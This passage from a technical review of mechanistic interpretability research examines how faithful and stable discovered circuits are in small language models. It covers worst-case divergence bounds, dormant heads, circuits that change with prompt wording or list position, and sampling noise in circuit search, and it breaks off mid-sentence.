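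The matched test gives better support. Its ten worst pairs contain ten different clean prompts, and seven of these involve a kiss or a necklace, compared with the two or three expected by chance. The pattern with men's and women's names does not appear. In three of the ten pairs, however, the first name in the corrupted prompt is also the giver's name in the clean prompt, so the ablation itself may have pushed the circuit towards the wrong name.

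### The dormant-component hypothesis

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the IOI pattern arises because parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary contexts and become active when romantic items appear. They call this a plausible hypothesis, but they do not identify any such component and leave the mechanism to future work. A direct test would be to look for heads that affect the answer in sentences about kisses but not in sentences about snacks, and then check whether adding them to the circuit removes the failures.

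If such heads exist, a search could miss them. Suppose a head changes the logit difference by 0.8 when the object is a kiss and has no effect otherwise. If kisses make up an eighth of the discovery set, the head's average effect is 0.1, and a search that keeps only the largest averages may discard it. If the discovery set contains no kisses, the average is zero.

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes such a head in Llama 2-7B, a language model from Meta. The head is active on code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia text. A dormant head puts most of its attention on the marker at the start of the text and copies almost nothing from there, so it adds little to the residual stream. To study this behavior, the researchers trained a small model to copy an earlier token when it saw certain trigger tokens, and otherwise to predict the next token from the current one alone. Removing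 the attention layer ruined the copying but did not affect the other predictions.

Dormancy also seems to be common. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 14 models in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*. They selected inactive heads separately for each input and set their outputs to zero. On average, they could remove more than 12% of the heads while keeping accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test within 1% of the original. The size of a head's output was a better guide to inactivity than its attention to the first token, which missed many of these heads. This evidence makes it more credible that romantic objects activate particular heads in GPT-2 small, but doesn't show that they do.

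The backup heads in the IOI circuit are dormant for a different reason. They become important when a researcher removes the main name movers, whatever the sentence is about. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that measurements of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Similarly, if a content-dependent head does nothing on any prompt in the discovery set, its effects there look the same as those of a head that never matters. Removing the main heads can reveal a backup, but revealing a head that responds to kisses probably requires a prompt that mentions a kiss or something similar enough to activate the head.

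### How many samples a bound needs

The maximum of a sample depends on luck and on the sample's size. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore also calculate how many pairs a researcher needs in order to put an upper bound on a percentile. The true 99th percentile is the divergence that 99% of all possible pairs do not exceed. Nobody can observe it directly, but a value slightly higher up the ranking of a sample will probably be at least as large. For a bound that holds with 95% probability and a margin of 0.5 percentage points, their exact calculation gives 1,049 pairs. It works as follows:

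1. Draw 1,049 pairs independently and rank their divergences from smallest to largest.
2. Add the margin to the percentile, which gives 99.5%. Since 99.5% of 1,049 is 1,043.8, round up to 1,044.
3. Use the 1,044th value, which is the sixth largest, as the upper bound.

This bound is too low only if five or fewer of the 1,049 pairs come from the worst 1%. About 10.5 are expected to, and the binomial probability of five or fewer is about 5%. A simpler general formula, 1 − exp(−2 × pairs × margin²), also gives a valid confidence level, but it needs 59,915 pairs for the same guarantee.

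The result holds for any distribution of divergences, provided that the draws are independent and come from the same distribution as the cases the bound is meant to cover.

The unrestricted experiment breaks the first assumption because its million pairs reuse the same 2,000 prompts. One troublesome corrupted prompt, such as the function with the "file" parameters, can affect a thousand pairs. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest counting the million pairs as 1,000 independent draws, which lowers the confidence for the same percentile and margin to about 93%. They drew the matched pairs independently, so the result applies directly to those pairs.

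The second assumption matters more for predicting behaviour on new inputs. A bound computed from sentences about eight objects doesn't cover sentences about a ninth. The researchers expect larger discrepancies on untested inputs, and ask what would happen if Mary had secret plans to give an atomic bomb, but they did not test this. For the buyer who inspects an agent's weights, a thousand simulated bargains would support a claim about further bargains drawn in the same way, but not about a situation an opponent chooses because the agent is likely to behave differently in it. Even within the tested distribution, the bound does not limit how large the divergence can be in the worst 1% of cases. For IOI with matched pairs, it rises from 2.49 at the 99th percentile to 8.83 at the maximum.

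*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses proof instead of sampling. It looks for circuits whose output provably stays within a fixed tolerance of the model's for every input in a continuous region, such as all points within a small distance of some known inputs. The guarantee covers only the specified region, and a sentence with a new object may fall outside it.

### Whether the extreme scores come from the measure

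uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso were not alone in finding large variation between prompts. Miller and colleagues measured the IOI circuit's faithfulness on individual prompts, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single examples, and asked researchers to report the worst case as well as the average.

Wu and colleagues reply to Miller and colleagues that this variation is "largely benign". They measure unfaithfulness as the distance of the normalised faithfulness score from 1. That score is the circuit's effect divided by the model's, where the effect is how much the preference for the right answer changes between the corrupted and the clean prompt. If the model's effect is close to zero, a small gap between the two effects produces a very large unfaithfulness. For example, if the model's effect is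 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the gap is only 0.20, but the unfaithfulness is 20. If the effects on another prompt are 0.80 and 0.50, the gap is larger, at 0.30, but the unfaithfulness is only 0.375.

Their experiments mostly fit this account. On a subject-verb agreement task, one sentence had an unfaithfulness of about 20, while most others from the same template had low values. The researchers had searched for a separate circuit for each sentence, so averaging over sentences could not be the cause. Unfaithfulness was usually highest where the model's effect was near zero. Without the division, the gap between circuit and model tended to be larger where the model's effect was larger.

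Circuits of equal size recover a smaller share of a weak effect than of a strong one, and division alone doesn't explain why. Wu and colleagues attribute this to "selective contribution scaling". When the model's effect is stronger on one prompt than on another, most of the increase comes from the edges that already contribute most, while the many minor edges contribute about the same. In a simplified example, the circuit's edges contribute 9 units on a strong prompt and all the others contribute 1, so the circuit accounts for 90% of the effect. On a weak prompt, the contributions are 1 and 0.8, so the same circuit accounts for only 56%.

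The researchers checked these relationships on three tasks, including IOI and greater-than, in two small models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The trends generally held, although many individual correlations were not statistically significant. In the greater-than task, the gap rose with the model's effect and then fell, so for that comparison they left out the prompts with the strongest effects.

This is a good explanation for the scores of tens of thousands of percent, but it doesn't explain the results of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso. They used KL divergence, which isn't divided by the model's effect, so a weak effect can't inflate it in this way. The model also has more than a slight preference for one name in the listed IOI failures. In the necklace sentence, it clearly favours "Stephen", while the circuit clearly favours "Jacob". Wu and colleagues found that the gap before division tends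 to grow with the model's effect, which suggests that large errors can occur where the model has a strong preference. Dividing by the effect would make those errors look smaller.

Wu and colleagues left KL divergence out of their main results because rounding sometimes turned very small probabilities into zeros, which makes the divergence infinite. They say their experiments with it gave no qualitatively different results, but they don't present those experiments. Their paper does not discuss *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*.

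KL divergence can also overstate a failure, because it has no upper limit. If the model gives a name a probability of nearly 1, a circuit that gives it one in a thousand scores about 7, and a circuit that gives it one in a million scores about 14, although both would almost always output something else. The exact size of the maximum means little, so a change in the most likely name is a more meaningful failure. This change occurs in all ten of the worst matched IOI pairs.

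## The same task in different wordings

Rare objects or a change of wording can make a circuit fail within its own task. Changes of wording are probably the more common problem, because people can phrase a request in many ways and a discovery set contains only a few of them. Most searches score every edge on every prompt, average the scores and return one circuit, which makes sense only if the network handles all the prompts in the same way. Three papers from 2026 tested that assumption, and all found that the circuit changes with the phrasing. Their conclusions differ, partly because two mainly compared the circuits' connections, while the third also ran each circuit on the other phrasings.

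### Tracing one circuit per prompt

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each indirect object identification (IOI) prompt instead of averaging across prompts. Their method, ACC++, needs one run of the network and no corrupted prompt. It looks for whatever makes an attention head attend to one word and not another.

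A head's attention from a destination word to a source word depends on a score, which the researchers split into parts:

score = sum over k of σₖ × (d · uₖ) × (vₖ · s)

Here d and s are the residual streams at the destination and the source. The head's weights determine the pairs of directions uₖ and vₖ, and σₖ sets how much each pair counts. A pair raises the score when d points along uₖ and s points along vₖ. Each residual stream is the sum of earlier components' outputs, so the researchers can split the score further by component. They call one component's output along one direction a signal.

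The tracing then goes backwards from the answer:

1. Start with the heads that directly raise the score of the right name.
2. For each head, rank the signals by how much they contribute to its attention to the source word.
3. Remove the highest-ranked signals one by one, recalculating the head's attention each time, until it falls below a threshold. For IOI the threshold is 2.5 times an even share, so with 16 words to attend to it is 2.5/16, or about 0.16.
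4. Keep the removed signals as edges of the circuit, and repeat the procedure for the heads that wrote them.

Such a circuit explains why heads attend where they do, which is a narrower claim than saying it reproduces the model's output. However, Franco and colleagues found that ablating the signals changes performance on IOI much more than ablating random signals does.

The researchers wrote 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 sentence frames and two name orders, and traced the ones that each model answered correctly. The opening clause names the receiver before the giver in the receiver-first order (ABBA in the literature), and the reverse in the giver-first order (BABA). They then measured the overlap between each pair of circuits and grouped the most similar ones.

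In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into one group for each name order, and the sentence frame made no clear difference. This pattern did not hold in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, where the circuits formed many small groups based on the wording of the frames and mostly unrelated to name order. In Gemma-2 2B, which is more than ten times as large, the circuits showed only a loose tendency to separate by name order, and several groups mixed both name orders and sentence frames.

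The groups were clearest when the researchers compared circuits by both edge and direction, and less clear when they compared only which heads and MLP layers were present. This fits the results for sentences that repeat both names, where GPT-2 small used the same heads but passed different information between them.

### Two signals for one head

The difference is clearest at head 9.9, one of the three main name movers in GPT-2 small. Franco and colleagues took the most typical circuit from each of the two groups and summed the signals arriving at each head. For many heads, the totals were similar in both circuits. For head 9.9, the totals at the destination word had a negative cosine similarity, meaning they pointed in partly opposite directions, and the similarity at the source word was near zero.

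A typical giver-first prompt is "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", and the answer is "Kelly". Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that the researchers describe as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6, one of the S-Inhibition heads, writes a matching signal at the final "to". Head 9.9 then attends from "to" to "Kelly" because the two signals match, and copies the name.

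A typical receiver-first prompt is "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", and the answer is "Justin". Justin comes first in the pair, so a search for the second item would find "Daniel". Head 9.9 instead receives more general signals, which the researchers describe as marking words that complete a sequence or mirror an earlier element. The head has the same function in both sentences but finds the name in different ways.

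The account agrees with earlier work by Kissane and colleagues, who found by another method that the circuit's position signal depends on whether the repeated name comes after "and", which is what distinguishes the two name orders. The descriptions of the signals are less certain. A language model wrote them from the passages in which each signal was strongest. For the signal from head 8.6, these were mostly code and mathematics in which "y" follows "x" or an item numbered 2 follows an item numbered 1. That supports the idea of a second item, but Franco and colleagues call such interpretations suggestive and not conclusive. The two example sentences differ in their names and frames as well as in name order, so a pair that differed only in order would make a cleaner comparison.

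Separate groups do not necessarily have very different mechanisms. In Pythia-160M, the researchers compared typical circuits for frames about "working at" and "commuting to" a place. Most signals matched almost one to one. The main difference was that the "commuting to" frame contains an extra "to", and head 4.5 also acts on the final "to", apparently marking it as the one that introduces the receiver.

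Translation changes the wording more drastically. Franco and colleagues wrote IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese for the multilingual model mGPT. The model used mostly the same components in all four languages, but some signals were specific to one language. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. Circuits for more closely related languages were also more alike, though four languages give only six pairs to compare.

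### Two groups of sentences for subject-verb agreement

Wu and colleagues found an even sharper division in GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, where the network should give singular verbs a higher probability than plural ones after a singular subject, and the reverse after a plural one. They took 1,000 sentences from 15 pairs of templates, one singular and one plural in each pair, and searched for a circuit on each sentence separately. The circuits fell into two groups according to their templates, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them.

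A possible reason is the position of the noun that determines the verb. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the network has to carry the information that "senators" is plural across several words. In "The teachers the parent", which could continue with "likes", the verb depends on "parent", the last word. Heads that move information between positions should therefore matter more for the first prompt.

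Wu and colleagues also swapped these two sentences' circuits, which have an edge overlap of only 0.13. The score is the total probability of verbs with the correct grammatical number minus that of verbs with the wrong one.

| Sentence | Full model | Its own circuit | The other sentence's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

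The circuit for the teachers works fairly well on the senators, but the circuit for the senators gives the wrong answer on the teachers. Wu and colleagues conclude that the senators circuit drives the output in the opposite direction from the intended one, but a circuit that did nothing would also leave the model preferring the plural. This is because everything outside the circuit keeps its activity from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for a plural verb. The circuit fails to transfer under either explanation. Telling them apart requires the model's score on the corrupted prompt, which their table leaves out.

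### One faithful circuit for two unrelated tasks

Searching sentence by sentence reveals such differences, but an ordinary search can hide them. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by mixing tasks. Besides IOI and addition, they used entity binding (given a list of objects in boxes, name the object in a particular box) and sequence completion (continue a list of names that has appeared before). They first confirmed that circuits for different tasks mostly do badly on each other's prompts, then ran one search on an even mixture of two tasks. They did ten such experiments across three models, using the gradient-based search EAP-IG and limiting every circuit to 5% of the edges. In one of them, the mixture of addition and boxes produced a circuit that is faithful to both tasks.

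GPT-2 small gave the most extreme result. The circuit for sequence completion scored −0.47 on IOI, worse than the network with everything ablated, and the IOI circuit scored 0.24 on sequence completion. The circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks scored 0.63 on both, about as high as each task's own circuit. Of its edges, 39% were shared only with the IOI circuit, 32% only with the sequence circuit, 27% with both and 2% with neither. Across all ten experiments, every mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks.

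This can happen because the search averages each edge's score over all the prompts. Suppose an edge scores 1 on every IOI prompt and 0 on every sequence prompt. In an even mixture its average is 0.5, still far above that of the many edges that matter for neither task, so the search keeps it, along with the edges that matter only for sequences. The mixture need not be even. When IOI prompts made up 30% of the discovery set in GPT-2 small, the circuit's faithfulness on IOI had already reached 88% of the dedicated circuit's.

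The result did not hold in two of the nine experiments that Rai and colleagues repeated with a cruder gradient method. In one of these, the circuit from a mixture of addition and boxes scored 0.71 on addition but 0.08 on boxes, so the search had in effect found a circuit for addition alone. A much slower method that ablates every edge directly did reproduce the result in GPT-2 small. A circuit's faithfulness score does not show whether the circuit combines mechanisms.

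This limits what can be learned from a broad discovery set. A buyer who wants to know how an agent bargains might reasonably mix emailed offers, formal contracts and spoken haggling, and find one circuit that is faithful to all three. But if the circuit contains a separate mechanism for each format, there may be no common rule that would extend to a fourth.

### How often circuits transfer between variants

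In the mixture experiments, the researchers knew that the tasks were different. To see whether the same thing happens within one task, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks. Some changed the difficulty, for example by adding a third person to an IOI sentence. Others changed the syntax or replaced the names with labels such as "Person X" and "Person Y". The researchers found a circuit for each variant and ran it on other variants that differed in only one respect.

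The researchers needed a threshold for when a borrowed circuit scored worse than the variant's own by more than noise. To set it, they repeatedly drew two random resamples of the same test prompts and scored the same circuit on both. The threshold was the difference in scores that 95% of these comparisons did not exceed, typically about 0.06. Across the three models, this gave 136 pairs of variants.

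| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Of the 136 pairs, 32% transfer in both directions. This figure doesn't estimate how often rewording breaks circuits in general, because 101 of the pairs come from entity binding and many share a variant. Sequence completion, where the variants differ in how far back the network must look to recognise the pattern, had no failures.

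Franco and colleagues found the two name orders in GPT-2 small in separate groups, but their circuits are one of the pairs that transfer in one direction. On receiver-first prompts, the giver-first circuit scores 0.55 and the receiver-first circuit 0.59, a difference within the noise. On giver-first prompts, the giver-first circuit scores 0.85 and the receiver-first circuit only 0.52. The giver-first circuit can therefore replace the receiver-first circuit on receiver-first prompts, which the grouping of circuits could not show. The giver-first circuit may contain most of what both orders need, plus something that only its own order uses, such as the route that marks the second item.

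The search sometimes returns a poor circuit, which explains some of the one-way results. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, the circuit found on lists of three boxes scores only 0.41 on its own test prompts, while the circuit found on lists of four boxes scores 0.90 on the same prompts. All six pairs that involve the three-box circuit count as transferring in one direction, because it does badly everywhere and any other circuit can replace it. These pairs are weak evidence about whether the model uses different mechanisms for longer lists.

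Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs that fail in both directions as their strongest evidence for different mechanisms. Three of these pairs, one in each of the three models, come from replacing names with labels in IOI. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scores 0.56 on labels, compared with 0.83 for the labels' own circuit. The circuit for labels scores 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the names' own circuit. Both gaps are well above the noise threshold of 0.04.

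Some of the other four are doubtful, because the test penalises only scores that are too low, although the ideal is 1. In Qwen, the circuit for the eighth object in a list scores 0.96 on prompts about the third object and "fails" because the third object's own circuit scores 1.08, even though 0.96 is closer to the full model. The rule also counts a transfer as successful when the score is far too high. The circuit for lists of eight boxes passes on lists of two with a score of 1.98, where the two-box circuit scores 1.11. Since the two-box circuit also fails on eight boxes, a rule that penalised distance from 1 would move this pair into the group where neither direction transfers. The exact counts therefore depend on the scoring rule, though several of the failures are too large for the rule to explain.

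Edge overlap is a poor substitute for the transfer test. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transfer in both directions, 0.55 for those that transfer in one and 0.45 for those that transfer in neither, all close to the 0.58 that Rai and colleagues report for circuits from two halves of the same variant. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuits for adding two numbers and for adding three have an overlap of 0.36, yet both score 0.93 on sums of two numbers and 0.90 on sums of three. Circuits that share few edges can evidently behave alike, which is a reason for caution about results that rest on overlap alone.

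### Why an item's position in a list matters

In the entity binding task, the prompt lists eight objects in eight boxes, beginning "The fan is in box E, the computer is in box H", and ends by asking what one box contains. The largest failures come from changing only whether the question concerns the first pair in the list, the second or a later one. In the corrupted prompt, the question names a box that isn't on the list, so the circuit has to carry the information about which box the question means.

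These are the faithfulness scores in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Position of the queried object | Circuit found on position 1 | Circuit found on position 8 | Circuit found on that position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.22 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

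On questions about the eighth object, the circuit found for that object scores 0.93 and the first object's circuit scores 0.27. Rai and colleagues describe this as one circuit falling from 0.93 on its own prompts to 0.27, but their full table gives the first object's circuit only 0.80 on its own prompts. The failure is severe from either starting score. The full model's accuracy was 96% for the first position and 99% for the seventh, so greater difficulty with later objects doesn't explain the failure.

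In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) give a reason why position matters. Earlier work had suggested that language models retrieve such facts by position. A model would identify box H as part of the second pair, then retrieve the second object. They found that this positional mechanism becomes unreliable in the middle of longer lists, and that models supplement it with two others. A lexical mechanism finds the object bound to the letter H, and a reflexive mechanism follows a direct pointer to the object itself, here "computer". The relative importance of the three mechanisms changes with position.

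If so, the edges that matter most for the first object may differ from those that matter most for a later one. A search on prompts about a single position ranks edges by how much they matter at that position, so the 5% budget may exclude edges that are needed at another. The prompts all ask the same kind of question, but the network uses the three mechanisms in different proportions to answer them.

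This explanation doesn't account for the whole pattern. The first object's circuit keeps most of its faithfulness up to the seventh object and then collapses on the eighth. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it also does worst on the eighth and last object, scoring 0.52, while that object's own circuit scores 0.91. If positional retrieval works best at the two ends of a list, the first object's circuit should do better on the eighth object than on those in the middle. Perhaps the network identifies the first and last positions through different components, or has a special route for the most recent object. Measuring the three mechanisms inside each circuit could test these ideas.

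Gradual testing can miss a sudden drop like this one. A researcher who tried the first object's circuit only on positions two to seven would have seen six fairly good scores, from 0.68 to 0.89, and no sign of the drop at the eighth.

### Three responses

Franco and colleagues respond by tracing a circuit for each prompt, seeing which prompts group together and describing one typical circuit per group. This avoids averaging different mechanisms together, and it can show that the same head uses different information in two sentences. But their comparison of three models shows that researchers can't choose the groups in advance. Templates that share a circuit in GPT-2 small have different ones in Pythia-160M, and in Gemma-2 2B neither classification of the templates works well. Tracing a new prompt also requires running the network on it, so researchers can't use past circuits to make a prediction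 unless they can tell beforehand which one the new prompt will use.

Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that a task can be phrased in endless ways and that different templates activate different circuits, so a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable. Anyone who intervenes on a circuit to change a model's behaviour therefore can't rely on getting the same effect with unseen templates. They also considered whether training a network to have very few nonzero weights would force it to use one circuit for all phrasings. They examined models that Leo Gao and colleagues had trained on computer code in this way, including one with 3.7 million nonzero weights out of 110 million. On a task about closing quotation marks, the average overlap between circuits for different templates was 0.31 in this model and 0.37 in a comparable ordinary one. Among the sparse models, those with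 fewer nonzero weights had more overlap between templates, but overlap between unrelated tasks rose to a similar extent. The increase may therefore mean only that each component has to serve more purposes.

Wu and colleagues' evidence justifies distrust of a circuit found on a few templates, but their argument for impossibility has a gap, because an unlimited number of templates doesn't imply an unlimited number of mechanisms. In their clearest example, the circuits from 15 pairs of templates fell into two groups, few enough for a researcher to describe. The argument also rests mostly on overlap, which can be low even when circuits compute the same thing, and at least one circuit for subject-verb agreement does carry over from templates to natural text. Their more modest proposal seems more useful. They suggest treating the similarity of circuits across templates as a rough measure of how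 confident one should be about an intervention, though transfer scores would probably serve this purpose better than overlap.

Rai and colleagues sort the prompts by mechanism before running the usual search. For each prompt, they record which edges account for 99% of the total attribution score. They compress each record to 20 numbers and group the prompts with a standard clustering algorithm, then search for one circuit per group. The sorting uses no information about which task or variant a prompt came from.

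When the discovery set combined different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. Within single tasks, the method also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit transfers. It put all the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts into groups made up mostly of their own variant, compared with 50% for random grouping. The circuits separated the variants less well, with different circuits clearly covering different variants in four of the seven pairs, compared with two for random groups. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. Within a task, the researchers had to tell the algorithm how many groups to form, because its automatic choice produced too many.

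Sorting first is the most promising of the three responses for someone with a large and varied set of prompts, since it can reveal that one faithful circuit contains several mechanisms. It helps less with a prompt outside that set. Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign a new example to a group, and a new example might not belong to any existing group. The buyer could sort a thousand familiar bargains, find a faithful circuit for each group and still not know which circuit, if any, the agent will use when an opponent makes an offer in a new form.

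## Circuits that look different but compute the same thing

Low edge overlap between two circuits has at least two possible explanations. The network may use different mechanisms for the two sets of prompts, as some of the failed transfers between wordings suggest, or the search may have chosen differently among edges that would do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tries to separate these explanations by keeping the task and prompt format fixed and changing only how common the words are.

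### Copying rare and common words

The task is to continue a repeated sequence. Each prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five words again. The model should then produce the target word. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated words with random ones, so the model has no pattern to copy.

The researchers tested five models from Pythia, a family of open language models whose training text is public. They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in that text. Each band had 703 lowercase words and the same mix of word lengths. A control condition drew on all four bands, with common words appearing more often. They ran the search three times for each model and condition, using freshly sampled words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

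The search method, ACDC, starts with the whole network and tests its edges one at a time. It removes an edge if resample-ablating it changes the output by less than a fixed threshold. The four models with more than 70 million parameters solved at least 92.9% of the prompts in every band. The smallest model solved only 30–67%, so its results are less informative.

In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits from different bands had an average edge overlap of 0.366, while circuits from repeated searches within one band overlapped by 0.385. The low overlap between bands is therefore not by itself good evidence of separate mechanisms for rare and common words. Across the five models, the difference between these two kinds of overlap was 0.013 to 0.032, which was statistically reliable but small compared with the variation that a new sample of words produced.

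The circuits also worked on each other's prompts. In the largest model, they averaged 88% accuracy on their own band and 86% on the others. Only 14% of a circuit's accuracy remained when the researchers kept just the edges found in all five conditions. But edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters.

In another test, the researchers added each band's own edges to the edges common to all five conditions. The average gain on other bands was 93–97% of the gain on the band itself in the four larger models, and 81% in the smallest. The researchers describe the added edges as those found in only one condition, but they probably added all the edges outside the common set. In every model, the gain on the circuit's own band equals the full circuit's lead over the common edges, yet edges found in only one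 condition contribute almost nothing in another of their analyses. If so, the test compared whole circuits. It still shows that the circuits transfer, but it provides less evidence about the edges peculiar to one band.

In the largest model, these averages combine unequal scores. Circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to circuit size. The search kept 3.2% of the network's edges for the rarest of the four bands and 2.5% for the most common, and the larger circuits contain most of what the smaller ones use. Even so, someone with only a common-word circuit would have wrongly expected the model to fail on many rare-word prompts.

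In one experiment that did not depend on the circuits, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the last word with its value from another prompt and checked whether the model gave the other prompt's answer. At the best layer, this happened at least 94% of the time in the four larger models, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. The model therefore seems to represent the answer in the same way for rare and common words. This is weaker evidence that it finds the answer in the same way, because the best layers were mostly near the end of the network, where the model may already have found the answer.

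### Keeping a component or keeping an edge

Whether these circuits look complete depends on which connections the test keeps. Suppose a head sends its output to 50 later components and the circuit includes three of those connections. Edge-level evaluation keeps the three and ablates the other 47. Source-level evaluation keeps all 50, because the head is the source of at least one edge in the circuit.

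The difference was largest for the edges common to all five conditions. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, these edges alone gave about 12% accuracy at edge level and about 97% at source level, an inflation of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the inflation was 22 points. A researcher using only source-level evaluation would have concluded that the common edges were nearly sufficient, although most of the accuracy came from connections the search had not selected.

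These figures describe a deliberately incomplete set of edges. The full circuits in the four larger models averaged 88–96% on their own bands at edge level, so source-level evaluation could inflate their scores much less. It is still a poor way to compare circuits, because restoring every outgoing connection can make two circuits with the same heads but different connections nearly identical.

### A check with two real mechanisms

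High transfer scores would mean little if the test could not detect different mechanisms, so the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy the word that had followed the query earlier in the prompt or answer from a table memorised in training.

Seven models learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, the researchers checked whether the rules depended on different components. In six models, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating the MLPs in the same layers did the reverse. The researchers ran the usual search only on these six.

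Circuits from repeated searches for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, not far above the 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. They were 58% accurate on the other rule, compared with 50% for choosing at random between the two rules' answers. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

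Another 75 circuits for subject-verb agreement, again found using one sentence format and nouns of varying frequency, gave similar results. The gain on other bands was 94–99% of the gain on the circuit's own band. In one of the five models, circuits had a statistically reliable advantage of 1.9 percentage points on their own band. Circuits for rare words were not larger this time, and in four models the imbalance in transfer was reversed, so these are not general effects of word frequency.

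The researchers acknowledge that they studied only one family of models, two tasks and one kind of variation. Their copying experiment could reliably detect an own-band advantage only if it was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all word positions together, so the test could miss two bands using the same edge at different positions. The two-rule models were built to have separate mechanisms, and mechanisms that compete inside an ordinary language model might be harder to tell apart. The researchers claim only that a structural difference is insufficient evidence of a different mechanism, not that every such difference is an artefact of the search.

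### Why a search can return several circuits

Redundancy is one reason circuits with different edges can compute the same thing. Suppose routes A and B carry the same information, either is enough to produce the answer, and the search discards any route whose removal changes the output by less than 0.0010. The search tests A first. Removing A changes the output by 0.0009, because B still works, so the search discards A. Removing B would now destroy the answer, so the search keeps B. On another sample of prompts, removing A changes the output by 0.0011, so the search keeps A and then discards B.

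This kind of pruning is called greedy because each decision is final and affects the next one. The search never goes back to check whether the circuit would be better with A instead of B. A very small difference between samples can therefore change which route is kept, and so can the order of testing.

The copying circuits fit this explanation. The researchers ranked edges by a separate measure of importance. Edges specific to one band mostly ranked at or below the cutoff for a circuit of that size, while edges common to all conditions ranked well above it. Only 1–2% of the band-specific edges appeared in all three searches on their own band. In the largest model, 21–27% of all edges did, yet a circuit from one search worked as well on another search's prompts as on its own. Keeping the edges that most of the repeated searches selected raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

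It is less clear how much redundancy the model itself contains. Ablating any one of the 75 circuits while keeping the rest of the network reduced accuracy to almost zero. If the model had a completely separate second route, accuracy should have stayed high. The circuits therefore probably share essential edges and differ mainly in their other parts.

### How much a new sample changes the circuit

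Sampling noise also affects searches that rank edges by their average score. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured how much the scores vary from prompt to prompt. Even when each edge's effect in GPT-2 small was calculated exactly, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With edge attribution patching, a fast approximation based on gradients, it often exceeded the mean. When the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts still has a standard error of 10% of the mean. An error of that size can reorder edges with similar scores, so an edge near the cut-off will enter some circuits and not others.

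The researchers then estimated how much the circuits would vary with another sample. They used the bootstrap, which draws prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, until the new set is as large as the old one. A typical large bootstrap sample omits about 37% of the original prompts. They drew 100 samples for each of three tasks in three models and ran a new circuit search on each sample. The average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.561. It was higher for newly generated datasets (0.790) and paraphrased prompts (0.799).

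Méloux and colleagues infer that the general mechanism is somewhat more robust to changes in meaning than to sampling noise. Their comparison with paraphrases is uneven because the paraphrase average covers only two of the three tasks, leaving out subject-verb agreement. Phrasing can still matter, since some circuits failed to transfer between wordings.

Many of the circuits were also very small and unfaithful. In one comparison of search settings in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the indirect object identification (IOI) circuits had 3 to 12 edges and gave a different answer from the full model on 69–82% of prompts. Replacing one edge in a three-edge circuit reduces the overlap to 0.5. These results show that the search is unstable but, unlike the transfer results for the copying task, they don't show that several good circuits exist.

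A larger sample reduces noise in the average scores, but if two different circuits explain the behaviour equally well, no amount of data will single out one as correct. Méloux and colleagues call this non-identifiability and note that their experiments don't establish it. They recommend reporting the overlap between at least 100 bootstrap circuits, and tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

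Better scoring can remove some of the noise. Wu and colleagues propose conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), a modification of the widely used method EAP-IG. Both change the input gradually from the corrupted prompt to the clean one and measure the gradient, or how sensitive the output is to an edge's activity, at each step. They combine the measurements differently:

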